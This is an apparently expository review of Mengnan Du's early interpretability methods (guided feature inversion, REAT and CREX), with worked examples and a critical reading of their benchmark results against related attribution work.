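# Mengnan Du's early methods for explaining deep networks, 2018 to 2019

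## Attribution in 2018 and the guided feature inversion method

Mengnan Du is a computer scientist who has co-written several surveys on explaining large language models. Before those, at Texas A&M University, he was first author of three papers on explaining the predictions of neural classifiers. The first, from 2018, deals with images. Two more followed in 2019, one on networks that read text word by word and one on training a classifier to rely on the evidence people would use.

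A neural classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input numbers using weights learned in training and passes the results to the layer above. For a photograph, the bottom layer receives the pixels and the top layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which a final step converts into a probability. Most image classifiers of the period were convolutional networks, whose middle layers hold channel maps. Each map is a coarse grid for one learned pattern, with high values where that pattern occurs in the picture. Such a network has millions of weights, and no one can tell from reading them why it classified a particular photograph as "dog".

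A post-hoc explanation accounts for one of a trained network's predictions without changing the network. It is usually an attribution, which *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines as a list of numbers, each giving one input feature's contribution to a chosen output. An attribution drawn as a heatmap over the pixels of an image is called a saliency map.

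Gradient methods compute how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. They are fast, but Fong and Vedaldi (2017) point out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that for a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w for every image, so it carries no information about any particular one. Perturbation methods blur or grey out part of the picture and record how far the score falls. LIME, a local surrogate method, cuts the image into patches, runs the network on many copies with some patches missing, fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and uses that model's coefficients as the attribution.

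Perturbation can produce misleading explanations, called artifacts, because it feeds the network abnormal inputs. A half-erased photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may not reflect how it classifies ordinary photographs. When Fong and Vedaldi used an algorithm to search for the region whose removal destroys a prediction, it sometimes produced a mask of structured swirls along the rim of a cup, or made sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole in front of it.

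A saliency map can be judged by whether it reflects what the model computes (faithfulness) or agrees with what people consider the right evidence (plausibility). *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) describes a hypothetical classifier that has seen snow only in pictures of polar bears and labels those pictures by the snow alone. A map that marks the snow is faithful to this classifier, while one that marks the bear is plausible but wrong about the model.

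### From feature inversion to a mask

The method in Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, starts from an older technique for finding out what a layer retains. Take an image x and record the activity f(x) that it produces at some layer. Then search for a new image x′ whose activity at that layer is as close as possible to the original's:

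minimise ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² + R(x′)

Here R is a penalty that keeps the result looking like a natural picture. Anything missing from the reconstruction is information the layer has discarded. This method, ordinary feature inversion, reveals something about the layer but does not score the pixels of x. The search also has a great deal of freedom because it can change every pixel.

Du and colleagues take most of that freedom away. Their search may not invent pixels. It may only decide, place by place, how much of the original to keep and how much to replace with an uninformative background p, such as a blurred copy of the same photograph. The decision is a mask m with values between 0 and 1, and the masked image is

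Φ = x⊙m + p⊙(1−m)

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The loss then has two parts, the distance between the late-layer activity of Φ and that of x, and a penalty on the size of the mask. Without the penalty the best mask would be 1 everywhere, which reproduces the image exactly and explains nothing. With it, the search has to find a small set of regions that is enough to rebuild what the late layer held.

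This is a stricter requirement than preserving one class score. A search can match a single score in some odd way, as the swirls on the cup show, while a layer's whole pattern of activity is presumably harder to reproduce by accident. The drawback is that a late layer represents everything prominent in the picture, so for a photograph of a dog beside a cat, the mask is likely to keep both animals, whichever class the user wants explained.

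A second stage therefore uses the network's output. It raises the probability of the target class for the masked image Φ and lowers it for the complement image, x⊙(1−m) + p⊙m, in which the marked regions are blurred and the rest is intact. For the class "dog", including the cat in the mask does not help raise the first probability, and leaving out part of the dog makes the second harder to lower. Dabkowski and Gal had already combined these two aims in one objective, under the names smallest sufficient region and smallest destroying region, and had used the same formula to blend image and background. Du and colleagues add the inversion stage and their way of building the mask.

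Guided feature inversion forms the mask as a weighted sum of the network's channel maps for the image, enlarged to the image's size, rather than optimising it pixel by pixel. The weights cannot be negative, and a penalty drives most of them to zero. Suppose a layer had only two channels on a two-by-two grid, with maps [4,0;0,0] and [0,2;0,0], where semicolons separate rows. Weights of 1 and 0.5 give the sum [4,1;0,0], and dividing by the largest entry gives the mask [1,0.25;0,0]. The top left of the image stays unchanged and the bottom half is blurred. In the top right, where the mask value is 0.25, a pixel of 0.8 whose blurred value is 0.4 becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

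Building the mask from channel maps limits artifacts because the search has few values to adjust. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, while the last convolutional layers of VGG-19, a standard network of the time, have 512 channels each. Channel maps at that depth are coarse and smooth once enlarged, so no choice of weights can produce a fine pattern on the rim of a cup. The ban on negative weights also prevents the search from creating odd shapes by subtracting one map from another. Fong and Vedaldi had addressed the same problem without using the network's internal layers. They learned a mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalised abrupt changes in it and shifted it at random during the search.

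One limitation is that the mask can only mark places where some late channel already responds, so part of the explanation is settled before the optimisation begins. In this respect the method resembles CAM and Grad-CAM, which need less computation and also build their maps as weighted sums of channel maps. *RISE* (2018), a paper on a rival masking method, describes Grad-CAM as taking its weights from the average gradient of the class score. Guided feature inversion instead searches for its weights separately for each image.

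### The localisation results

The main experiment uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. Each saliency map is turned into a box by keeping the points above a threshold and drawing the tightest rectangle around them. The map counts as an error if the area where this rectangle overlaps a human-drawn box is less than half the total area the two cover.

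Du and colleagues report an error of 38.2%, the second-best figure in their comparison, behind the 36.9% of real-time saliency, Dabkowski and Gal's method. They copied the other methods' scores from earlier papers, mostly from Fong and Vedaldi, who had taken the CAM score from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. Their comparison omits several methods that the earlier papers list. The table below restores three of them: Excitation Backprop, Grad-CAM and Feedback, which searches for the small part of the network's activity that best supports the class. It also adds a baseline that draws the same central rectangle, half the area of the image, on every photograph.

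| Method | Localisation error | Who reported it | In Du's comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time saliency | 36.9% | Dabkowski and Gal | yes |
| Guided feature inversion | 38.2% | Du and colleagues | yes |
| Feedback | 38.8% | Zhang and colleagues | no |
| Excitation Backprop | 39.0% | Fong and Vedaldi | no |
| Gradients | 41.7% | Fong and Vedaldi | yes |
| Mask (Fong and Vedaldi's own method) | 43.2% | Fong and Vedaldi | yes |
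| Central rectangle | 46.3% | Dabkowski and Gal | no |
| Grad-CAM | 47.5% | Fong and Vedaldi | no |
| CAM | 48.1% | Zhang and colleagues | yes |

With those three included, the lead over the next method shrinks from 3.5 percentage points to roughly half a point. Even this smaller lead is hard to interpret, because the copied scores come from GoogLeNet and Du and colleagues ran their own method on VGG-19. Changing the network can shift the error by more than half a point. Real-time saliency, for example, has an error of 39.8% on the older AlexNet and 36.7% on ResNet-50.

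The error also depends on how the threshold is set. Fong and Vedaldi tried three ways of setting it, and the plain gradient method's error ranged from 41.7% to 46.0% on the same maps. Du and colleagues set theirs at a multiple of the map's mean value. They give the best multiple as 1.1 in one table and 1.5 in another, but the grid they describe searching, in steps of 0.5, does not contain 1.1. For one of the tables they tuned on the validation set, though a held-out set would have been safer. These problems may change the error only slightly, but the lead is under one point, so even a small change could erase it.

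A larger worry is that the results depend on the choice of layer. The error ranged from 38.2% to 54.0% across the layers Du and colleagues used, and with the worst layer the method does worse than drawing the same rectangle on every photograph. To explain a new network, a user would first have to find the right layer, and the obvious way to do that is to check the results against boxes drawn by humans. The choice of layer also matters for the comparison with other methods. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) argues that applying different methods at different layers skews any ranking of them, so it evaluates all its methods at the same layers.

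### Pointing, speed and robustness

The second test, Zhang and colleagues' pointing game, uses only the highest point of each map. If that point lies on an object of the named class, the method scores a hit. On VOC07, a set of photographs that often contain several kinds of object, Du and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.547 for guided feature inversion, 0.550 for Grad-CAM and 0.483 for always pointing at the centre. Guided feature inversion is therefore about as accurate as Grad-CAM, which needs one backward pass through the network and no search.

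These figures do not fit the rest of the literature. Zhang and colleagues report 69.5% for the centre on the VOC07 test images. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), which re-ran the game with fresh implementations, reports 69.6% for the centre, 76.3% for gradients and 86.6% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16. A different classifier might explain a gap for Grad-CAM but not for the centre, because pointing at the middle of a photograph involves no classifier. The 21-point gap for the centre must come from the choice of images or from the scoring; Zhang and colleagues, for instance, allow a margin of 15 pixels around each object. Grad-CAM beats the centre by 17 points in the 2019 paper and by fewer than 7 in Du's, so his version of the game distinguishes a good method from a blind guess much less clearly.

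Guided feature inversion's most obvious weakness is speed. It takes about 8 seconds per image on VGG-19 because it runs a separate search for each one, so the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet would take more than four and a half days. Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate network on 250,000 images to produce masks directly, and it processes more than a hundred images a second. Guided feature inversion has the advantage of needing no training, and Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that a network trained to produce masks may introduce its own biases.

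Du and colleagues support their claim that the method is robust with only one adversarial image, a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. A year earlier, Fong and Vedaldi had tested their masks on 5,000 adversarial images, and in about 41% of cases applying the mask restored the label that the network had given the clean photograph. They also found that masks for adversarial images looked abnormal enough for a classifier to tell them from ordinary masks with 93.6% accuracy. This makes it doubtful that a map should stay stable when an image is altered in this way, because a faithful map may have to change when the network's answer does.

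### What a box around an object can test

All the accuracy figures above compare saliency maps with boxes that people drew around objects, so they measure plausibility. A box records where the dog is, but the network's evidence for "dog" may lie elsewhere. In the polar bear example, the faithful map would fail this test.

Real classifiers behave this way often enough to matter. For one photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", Fong and Vedaldi's mask marked a spoon but not the jar of sauce. When they hid each object by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the score more, probably because the training pictures for that class contain more spoons than jars. The mask would still count as an error in the localisation test. Fong and Vedaldi say they did not expect their method to do well on localisation, because it looks for the smallest decisive part of an image, and that they ran the test for completeness.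 Their method is five points behind guided feature inversion in Du's comparison, but some of that gap may only reflect a difference in aim.

The two tests also rank methods differently. Zhang and colleagues propose two versions of Excitation Backprop, a plain one and a contrastive one that cancels whatever the target class shares with the others. Using GoogLeNet, the contrastive version scores 85.1% in the pointing game on VOC07, against 79.3% for the plain version, but its error on ImageNet boxes is 57.0%, against 38.7%. They attribute this to the box test favouring maps that cover the whole of the dominant object, while the contrastive version marks only the most distinctive part. A map that correctly marks a dog's face will fail the box test if the face takes up a fifth of the dog's box. Guided feature inversion probably benefits on this test, because its mask has to preserve a layer's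 entire activity, which favours keeping the entire animal.

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) examined the neighbouring field of locating objects using image labels alone. They proved that the task has no general solution. If water is a stronger sign of "duck" than a duck's feet are, no threshold on the class evidence can separate the bird from its background, even for a learner that knows the true probabilities. They also found that much of the field's reported progress came from thresholds and other settings that researchers had tuned using boxes drawn by humans. With equal tuning data and the best threshold for every method, the five most recent methods made no major improvement on the 2016 method CAM.

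Choe and colleagues left attribution methods out of their experiments, so their results don't directly test Du's method. They do affect how to read his 38.2%, which also depends on a tuned threshold and a well-chosen layer. The proof about ducks also means that even a perfectly faithful map would sometimes have to mark the water, which would be scored as an error. The localisation score is therefore decent evidence that guided feature inversion finds objects, but weak evidence that it finds what the network relies on.

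Better evidence would have to come from elsewhere, but nobody outside Du's group appears to have published a comparison that includes the method. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) uses a similar idea, though it does not cite Du. It trains a small network to produce a mask that preserves both a classifier's prediction and its internal activity. It matches that activity at five layers of ResNet-18, whereas Du's loss matches one layer. Each pixel of the mask is either on or off. To guard against artifacts, the loss also requires the prediction to survive when random content replaces everything outside the mask, a requirement missing from Du's loss. The masks can be very small, and the one for a photograph of an otter kept about 2% of the pixels, mostly face and fur. When the network labelled a wooden toilet seat a paint brush, the mask fell on the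 decorative print, which a box around the seat would not have revealed. But the paper offers only examples, with no measurements against other methods, so it leaves open whether matching internal activity produces more faithful masks than matching the class score alone.

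## Splitting a recurrent network's prediction into word contributions (2019)

Guided feature inversion runs a separate search for every image. Du's next method, REAT (short for recurrent attribution), explains predictions about text and needs only one pass through the network and some algebra. Du, Liu and colleagues describe it in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019). REAT writes the logit of a class as a sum with one term for each word.

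### Recurrent networks and gates

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and stores information about the words so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current word. After the last word, n, a final layer multiplies the hidden state hₙ by a row of weights W for each class, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The result is that class's logit, z = W·hₙ.

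The GRU and the LSTM, the two standard designs of the time, use gates to control how much of the old state survives each step. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another list entry by entry. The network computes it from the current word and the previous hidden state. In a GRU, the update gate u mixes the old state with new content g:

hₜ = uₜ⊙hₜ₋₁ + (1−uₜ)⊙gₜ

An entry keeps nine tenths of its old value where u is 0.9 and one tenth where u is 0.1. An LSTM has a separate memory, the cell state c. A forget gate f scales down the old memory and an input gate i scales the new content g, so that cₜ = fₜ⊙cₜ₋₁ + iₜ⊙gₜ. An output gate o controls how much of the memory reaches the hidden state, hₜ = oₜ⊙tanh(cₜ), where tanh squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. A bidirectional GRU, or BiGRU, runs one GRU forwards over the text and another backwards, and joins their final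 states end to end.

### From the naive score to REAT

A simple way to score a word is by how much it changes the hidden state, W(hₜ − hₜ₋₁). The state starts at zero, so these naive scores add up to the logit, Whₙ. But the naive score doesn't account for the gates, which discard parts of the state at later steps. A word early in a long review can change the state a great deal when the network processes it, yet have almost no effect on it by the last word.

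REAT starts from an update rule that covers several designs:

hₜ = αₜ⊙hₜ₋₁ + new evidence

Here αₜ is the share of the old state that survives step t. The new evidence from word t is therefore hₜ − αₜ⊙hₜ₋₁, and every later step shrinks it by that step's α. What remains at the end gives the word's score:

S(t) = W[(hₜ − αₜ⊙hₜ₋₁)⊙αₜ₊₁⊙…⊙αₙ]

The score for a phrase that runs from word i to word j has the same form:

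S(i to j) = W[(hⱼ − αᵢ⊙…⊙αⱼ⊙hᵢ₋₁)⊙αⱼ₊₁⊙…⊙αₙ]

Take a three-word sentence and a network whose hidden state is a single number, with W = 2:

| Word | h | α | Naive score | REAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | – | 1.6 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.16 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −2.6 | 2 × (−0.5 − 0.2 × 0.8) × 0.5 = −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.70 |
| Sum | | | 0.2 | 0.20 |

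Word 1 is the strongest evidence for the class by the naive score, although only a tenth of what it added is left at the end. Word 3 is the strongest by the REAT score.

The GRU fits the update rule exactly, with α equal to the update gate u. For a BiGRU, REAT scores each word in both directions and adds the results. The LSTM is harder because only its cell state follows the rule. Du and colleagues treat tanh(c) as if it were c, which gives αₜ = fₜ⊙oₜ/oₜ₋₁. This approximation is accurate for small values of c (tanh(0.3) is 0.29) but poor for large ones (tanh(2) is 0.96). α can also exceed 1, in which case it cannot be the fraction of earlier information that is kept. For example, if the forget gate is 0.9 and the output gate rises from 0.3 to 0.9, α is 2.7.

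Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, had already made the same correction for LSTMs. They first scored words by the change in tanh(c), found that this produced many false positives, and then took the later forget gates into account. Their version keeps the tanh, so it does not need Du's approximation. To test it, they extracted high-scoring phrases from an LSTM that answered questions about films and used those phrases as simple matching rules. The rules gave the right answer 74.3% of the time with the correction and 69.4% without it, compared with 80.1% for the LSTM itself. REAT's main addition is that it also covers GRUs and bidirectional networks.

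### What the formulas imply

The formulas make the scores add up to the logit whatever α is, which the paper does not mention. Each word's term contains its hidden state multiplied by all the later α's, and the next word's term subtracts the same quantity, so everything cancels except hₙ. In the example, setting both α's to 0.9 gives scores of 1.30, −2.20 and 1.10, and setting both to 0 gives 0, 0 and 0.2. Both sets add up to 0.2. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the scores are faithful, and it would not reveal any error in the LSTM approximation.

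For "The fight scenes are fun but it grows tedious", the LSTM was 96.2% confident that the review was positive, and the BiGRU was 62.7% confident that it was negative. REAT gave the words mostly positive scores for the LSTM and mostly negative ones for the BiGRU. Du and colleagues treat this agreement between scores and predictions as evidence for REAT. The evidence is weaker because scores that must add up to the logit will tend to match the prediction even when the split between words is wrong.

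The same cancellation makes a phrase score equal to the sum of its word scores. In the example, words 2 and 3 together get 2 × (0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.04, the sum of their separate scores, −0.66 and 0.70. Du and colleagues justify phrase scores with the sentence "I do not dislike cabin cruisers", where scores for single words may mark "dislike" as negative and miss that "not dislike" is positive. But REAT's phrase score only adds up the word scores, so it cannot capture anything they miss.

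However, the word scores may already include some of the effect of "not". A GRU computes its gates and new content partly from the previous hidden state, which already reflects "not" when the network processes "dislike". REAT then counts the reversal as part of the new evidence from "dislike". In the backward half of a BiGRU, which processes "dislike" first, REAT assigns the reversal to "not" instead. A REAT score thus measures what changed at a word's position given everything the network had already processed, rather than the contribution of the word itself.

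### The experiments

Du and colleagues trained a GRU, an LSTM and a BiGRU on film reviews (SST2) and on Yelp reviews. To test faithfulness, they took 142 SST2 texts made of two parts joined by "but", deleted the part with the higher score, and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. They avoided deleting single words because that can break the grammar, which can itself change the probability. Partly erased photographs can cause the same problem for image classifiers.

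A second test used 78 texts from SST2 and 99 from Yelp, each containing both a positive and a negative word from published sentiment lists. A method passes on a text if it scores the positive word higher than the negative word as evidence for the positive class.

| Test | Network | REAT | Naive score | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (fall in probability) | GRU | 0.311 | 0.213 | 0.301 |
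| | LSTM | 0.318 | 0.207 | 0.253 |
| | BiGRU | 0.196 | 0.114 | 0.178 |
| Sentiment words, SST2 | GRU | 85.9% | 79.5% | 84.6% |
| | LSTM | 89.7% | 87.2% | 80.8% |
| | BiGRU | 88.5% | 92.3% | 85.9% |
| Sentiment words, Yelp | GRU | 87.9% | 55.6% | 84.8% |
| | LSTM | 83.8% | 83.8% | 82.8% |
| | BiGRU | 92.9% | 86.9% | 90.9% |

The results most clearly show that accounting for forgetting helps. In the deletion test, REAT beats the naive score by 0.08 to 0.11 on every network, and for the GRU on Yelp it raises the sentiment result from near chance to 87.9%.

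REAT's lead over other methods is much less secure. The closest rival is usually gradient times input, which multiplies each word's vector by the gradient of the output. In the deletion test, each method chooses between two parts of a text, so two methods' scores differ only because of the texts where they choose differently. REAT's lead of 0.010 on the GRU could come from two of the 142 texts, although its lead on the LSTM would require at least ten. In the sentiment test, REAT scores highest or ties for highest in five of the six settings, but never leads by more than three texts. The naive score wins the sixth, also by three texts.

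The deletion test also lacks the simple baseline of always deleting the part after "but". That part often determines a review's overall sentiment, and in a forward network its contribution has had less time to fade, so REAT may score it higher for reasons unrelated to its content. REAT scores a part by adding up its word scores, as the other methods do, so this step cannot explain why they did worse, though Du and colleagues give it as part of the reason.

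At least one rival method also looks weaker than it should. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, passed the sentiment test on only 33% to 59% of texts. Du and colleagues seem to have used its scores without their signs, which would have kept it from distinguishing evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) had earlier compared five methods on film reviews. Integrated gradients came second, with a correlation of 0.72 between its scores and the word weights of a simple linear classifier.

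The sentiment test measures plausibility, since its word lists are based on what people think the words mean. If a network has learned a word wrongly, a faithful explanation will fail the test. The three networks misclassify almost a fifth of SST2 reviews, so they may have learned some words wrongly.

In the paper's most convincing example, the LSTM misclassified a review calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, and REAT gave "terribly" the highest score for that prediction. Replacing "terribly" with "extremely" made the network 81.29% confident that the review was positive, and replacing it with "very" made it 99.53% confident. In another review, changing "extremely effective" to "terribly effective" turned a 99.74% positive prediction into a 99.00% negative one. Du and colleagues suggest that "terribly" appeared too rarely in the training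 data for the network to learn its use as an intensifier.

This is better evidence of faithfulness than a match with a word list, because changing the input tests the network directly. But the test covers only a few sentences, and deleting each word in turn might well have exposed the same error. The paper's proposed remedies include a training penalty that discourages reliance on superficial cues, an idea close to Du's next method.

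### Contextual decomposition

The comparison leaves out the most relevant competing method, contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues had published a year earlier for LSTMs. Contextual decomposition scores a chosen phrase as a unit. It splits every hidden state into two parts, hₜ = βₜ + γₜ, where βₜ comes from the phrase alone and γₜ includes everything that involves other words. The phrase's score is W·βₙ.

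The method carries this split through the network with two operations. Where the LSTM applies tanh to a sum, the method averages each term's contribution over the possible orders of adding the terms. Suppose the phrase and the rest of the sentence each contribute 1 to the sum. The phrase adds tanh(1) = 0.76 if it comes first and tanh(2) − tanh(1) = 0.20 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.48. Where a gate multiplies content, the method expands the product and assigns to β only the terms that come from the phrase alone or from the phrase and one of the network's constants.

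In the phrase "not dislike", "not" can affect a gate while "dislike" affects the content. A term that combines these two effects counts towards the phrase's score but not towards either word's score. Subtracting the two word scores from the phrase score therefore isolates the interaction between the words, whereas in REAT this difference is always zero.

Murdoch and colleagues tested several methods on film reviews in which a long phrase has the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74 and gradient times input 0.61. Murdoch and Szlam's corrected score, the method most similar to REAT, got 0, and its scores were higher for negative phrases than for positive ones. Du and colleagues needed to run this test more than any other, although REAT may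 not fail in the same way because it handles the output gate and the tanh differently.

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) later found problems with contextual decomposition as well. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, they argue that a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its word scores, and that it should stay the same when the surrounding sentence changes. Contextual decomposition meets the first condition but not the second, because its way of splitting tanh depends on the other words. REAT meets neither. On an LSTM trained on film reviews, allowing for interactions did not by itself make phrase scores more plausible. Contextual decomposition's phrase scores had a correlation of 0.47 with human sentiment ratings, compared with 0.54 for GradSHAP, which adds up word scores, and 0.56 for running the phrase through the network on its own.

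### Tests with known answers

Faithfulness is easier to measure when the right explanation is known in advance. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. A correct explanation should give each number a score that tracks its value, with the sign reversed for the number the network subtracts.

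Contextual decomposition was almost perfect on addition but failed on subtraction, where the network has to track which number came first. Its scores correlated at −26% and −50% with the two numbers, when they should have been close to 100% and −100%. Arras and colleagues suspect that its approximation breaks down when gates are almost fully open or shut. For any chosen word, the parts of the output that come from β and γ add up exactly to the whole, but on subtraction this split still assigned credit incorrectly.

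One version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passed both tasks. LRP works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The successful version assigns no score to the gates and all of it to the content they multiply. REAT similarly treats α as a fixed multiplier, which might help it on these tasks, but Arras and colleagues did not test it. Contextual decomposition's failure on subtraction mattered less for real text. When they deleted the highest-scoring words from film reviews, it did almost as well as LRP.

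Ignoring the gates can produce misleading scores, as Hao (2020) showed in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* by setting an LSTM's weights by hand. One task was to detect whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. In one of Hao's networks for this task, the forget gate wipes the memory at every step, so information about earlier letters survives only by influencing how the network processes the next one. For the string "acb", LRP gave the whole score to "b", although the answer depends equally on "a". Hao then removed letters in order of their LRP scores until no pair remained. This required removing 96.0% of the string on average, about the same as when removing letters at random, while the best possible order required removing 42.7%.

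Hao did not test REAT, but REAT's formula implies the same failure. When the forget gate is near zero, α is also near zero, unless the output gate changes enormously between steps. Every word before the last then gets a score near zero, even though the scores still add up to the logit. A trained network is unlikely to be this extreme, but it can pass information along in the same way, and REAT attributes that information to the later word.

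*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete, roughly, if its scores add up to the output, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. REAT works from a network's internal gates and need not be linear, so the theorem may not cover it. But the result does show that completeness is little guarantee of a reliable explanation. The paper also found that, once the user has defined a concrete question, running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, as the "terribly" swap does on a small scale, can work better than many complex attribution methods.

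### Additive decomposition in transformers

Transformers, which have replaced recurrent networks in most language models, process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer adds its output to a running vector for every token, so the final logit is again a sum that researchers can try to trace back to the input. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) extends contextual decomposition to transformers to find the components that carry out a given task. *LaTIM* (2025) applies token-by-token decomposition to Mamba, a newer design that keeps a running state, as a recurrent network does.

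The method most like REAT is *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It splits each token's vector into one part per input token and carries the parts through the network. It holds fixed the attention weights, which control how much one token's vector draws on another's, and the activations of the feed-forward units. The parts add up exactly to the logit, but as with α in REAT, this does not show that the split is right. For instance, DePass has to divide each feed-forward unit's output among the tokens, and any shares that add up to one would preserve the total.

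Hong and colleagues therefore also tested their scores by masking tokens. Llama-2-7b answered 57.5% of a set of factual questions correctly when given only the question, but 10.2% when the prompt also contained false information. Masking the tokens that DePass linked to an internal signal of untruthfulness raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier masking method. On another dataset, the earlier method did better for two of the six models.

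*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of split matters. Arras and colleagues explained why models choose a singular or plural verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. ALTI-Logit, which holds the attention weights fixed, succeeded on 86.7% of sentences for GPT2-small but 69.0% for Llama-3.2-1B. AttnLRP, which assigns part of the credit to the attention weights, succeeded on 70.5% for GPT2-small and 88.4% for Llama-3.2-1B. Both methods decompose the same difference between two logits, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the methods' ranking reverses.

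Explaining a difference between logits also avoids a weakness of REAT, which explains one class's logit at a time. A word that adds 1 to the logits of both "positive" and "negative" gets a sizeable score for each, even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. *IG-Lens* (2026) describes a related problem in transformers. Because the step from logits to probabilities is strongly nonlinear, contributions that add up to a logit do not give contributions that add up to the probability. *IG-Lens* splits the probability itself exactly, but across layers rather than words.

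## Training classifiers to use the evidence people marked (2019)

The recurrent networks in the REAT experiments classified every SST2 training review correctly but did much worse on the test reviews, so Du and colleagues suspected that the networks had memorised accidental patterns. They proposed a training penalty to discourage this but left it for later work.

*Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents a penalty of this kind called CREX, short for "credible explanation". Unlike Du's earlier methods, CREX computes explanations during training and adjusts the network's weights to bring them closer to rationales, the parts of a text that annotators marked as the reasons for its label. In one negative film review, the annotator marked "so badly put together" and "miserable pacing and stray plot threads". Later papers call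 this general approach explanation regularisation.

### Scoring words by deletion

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from what its designers want. It adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. An explanation can therefore be part of the loss only if it is differentiable, meaning that we can calculate how it changes when the weights change slightly. Du and colleagues also wanted a method that works for any architecture, which ruled out REAT and guided feature inversion because each relies on the internals of one kind of network.

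CREX scores a word by deleting it. The score of word t for class c is the resulting fall in that class's probability:

s(t,c) = f_c(x) − f_c(x without t)

This requires only the network's outputs, which are differentiable. Because deleting a single word can break the grammar, CREX deletes phrases of m words and averages the results for all m phrases that contain the word. With m = 2, the score for "badly" in "so badly put" averages the effects of deleting "so badly" and "badly put". For long texts, CREX deletes whole sentences and gives each sentence a score. The drawback is the extra computation, since every deletion means running the network again.

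### The losses

The first loss penalises scores outside the rationale:

g_conf = (1/C) Σ_c Σ_t (1−r_t)|s(t,c)|

Here C is the number of classes, and r_t is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other. Suppose the three words of a short review have scores of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.15 for "positive", and the annotator marked only the second. The unmarked scores add to 0.20. With two classes, the scores for "negative" are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so the average over both classes is also 0.20. The marked word's score does not count toward the penalty. A network that did not use the text would have a penalty of zero, and only the ordinary loss for wrong labels prevents this.

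The second loss concerns x′, the text without its rationale. The film review above becomes "The movie is that even the most casual viewer may notice the", and the network should no longer be able to tell whether it is positive or negative. The loss is

g_unc = −|f_y(x) − f_y(x′)| − α cos(e, q)

where y is the correct class, e holds the absolute scores of the remaining words, scaled to add up to 1, and q gives every word an equal share. The cosine is highest when no remaining word stands out, and α sets how much this counts.

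The first term measures uncertainty only roughly. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.50, the term is −0.49. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the term is −0.98, which training treats as better even though the network is 99% confident in the wrong class.

The second loss penalises a problem that the first can miss. Suppose a network recognises a film by its title, which appears in two unmarked sentences. Deleting either sentence leaves the title in the other, so both get scores near zero and the first loss barely penalises them. But deleting the whole rationale leaves the prediction unchanged, and the second loss penalises that.

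For texts without rationales, CREX simply adds up all the absolute scores and averages over the classes, which gives 0.80 in the three-word example. This sparsity penalty favours explanations that depend on few words. The full objective is

L = L_label + λ₁(g_conf + β g_unc) + λ₂ L_sparse

with each loss averaged over the texts it applies to. Du and colleagues set β to 1 and λ₂ to 0.00001, and chose λ₁ separately for each network, between 0.0001 and 0.05.

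### The experiments

Du and colleagues trained a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a self-attention model, which reads the text with a bidirectional LSTM and learns which parts to weight most heavily. They trained the models on 1,500 film reviews, which averaged 794 words with 125 marked words, and 4,000 beer reviews, which averaged 113 words with 19 marked words. For the beer reviews, the models judged only the reviewer's opinion of the beer's appearance. All results are averages of three runs.

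The paper uses "credibility" to mean agreement between a model's explanations and human rationales. It measures this with a symmetric KL divergence, which is zero when the explanation's scores are spread over the text exactly as the rationale is. CREX reduced the divergence for all three networks on both datasets, by 0.23 to 0.62. The largest drop was for the CNN on the film dataset, from 2.86 to 2.24. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets barely changed, rising in four cases and falling in two.

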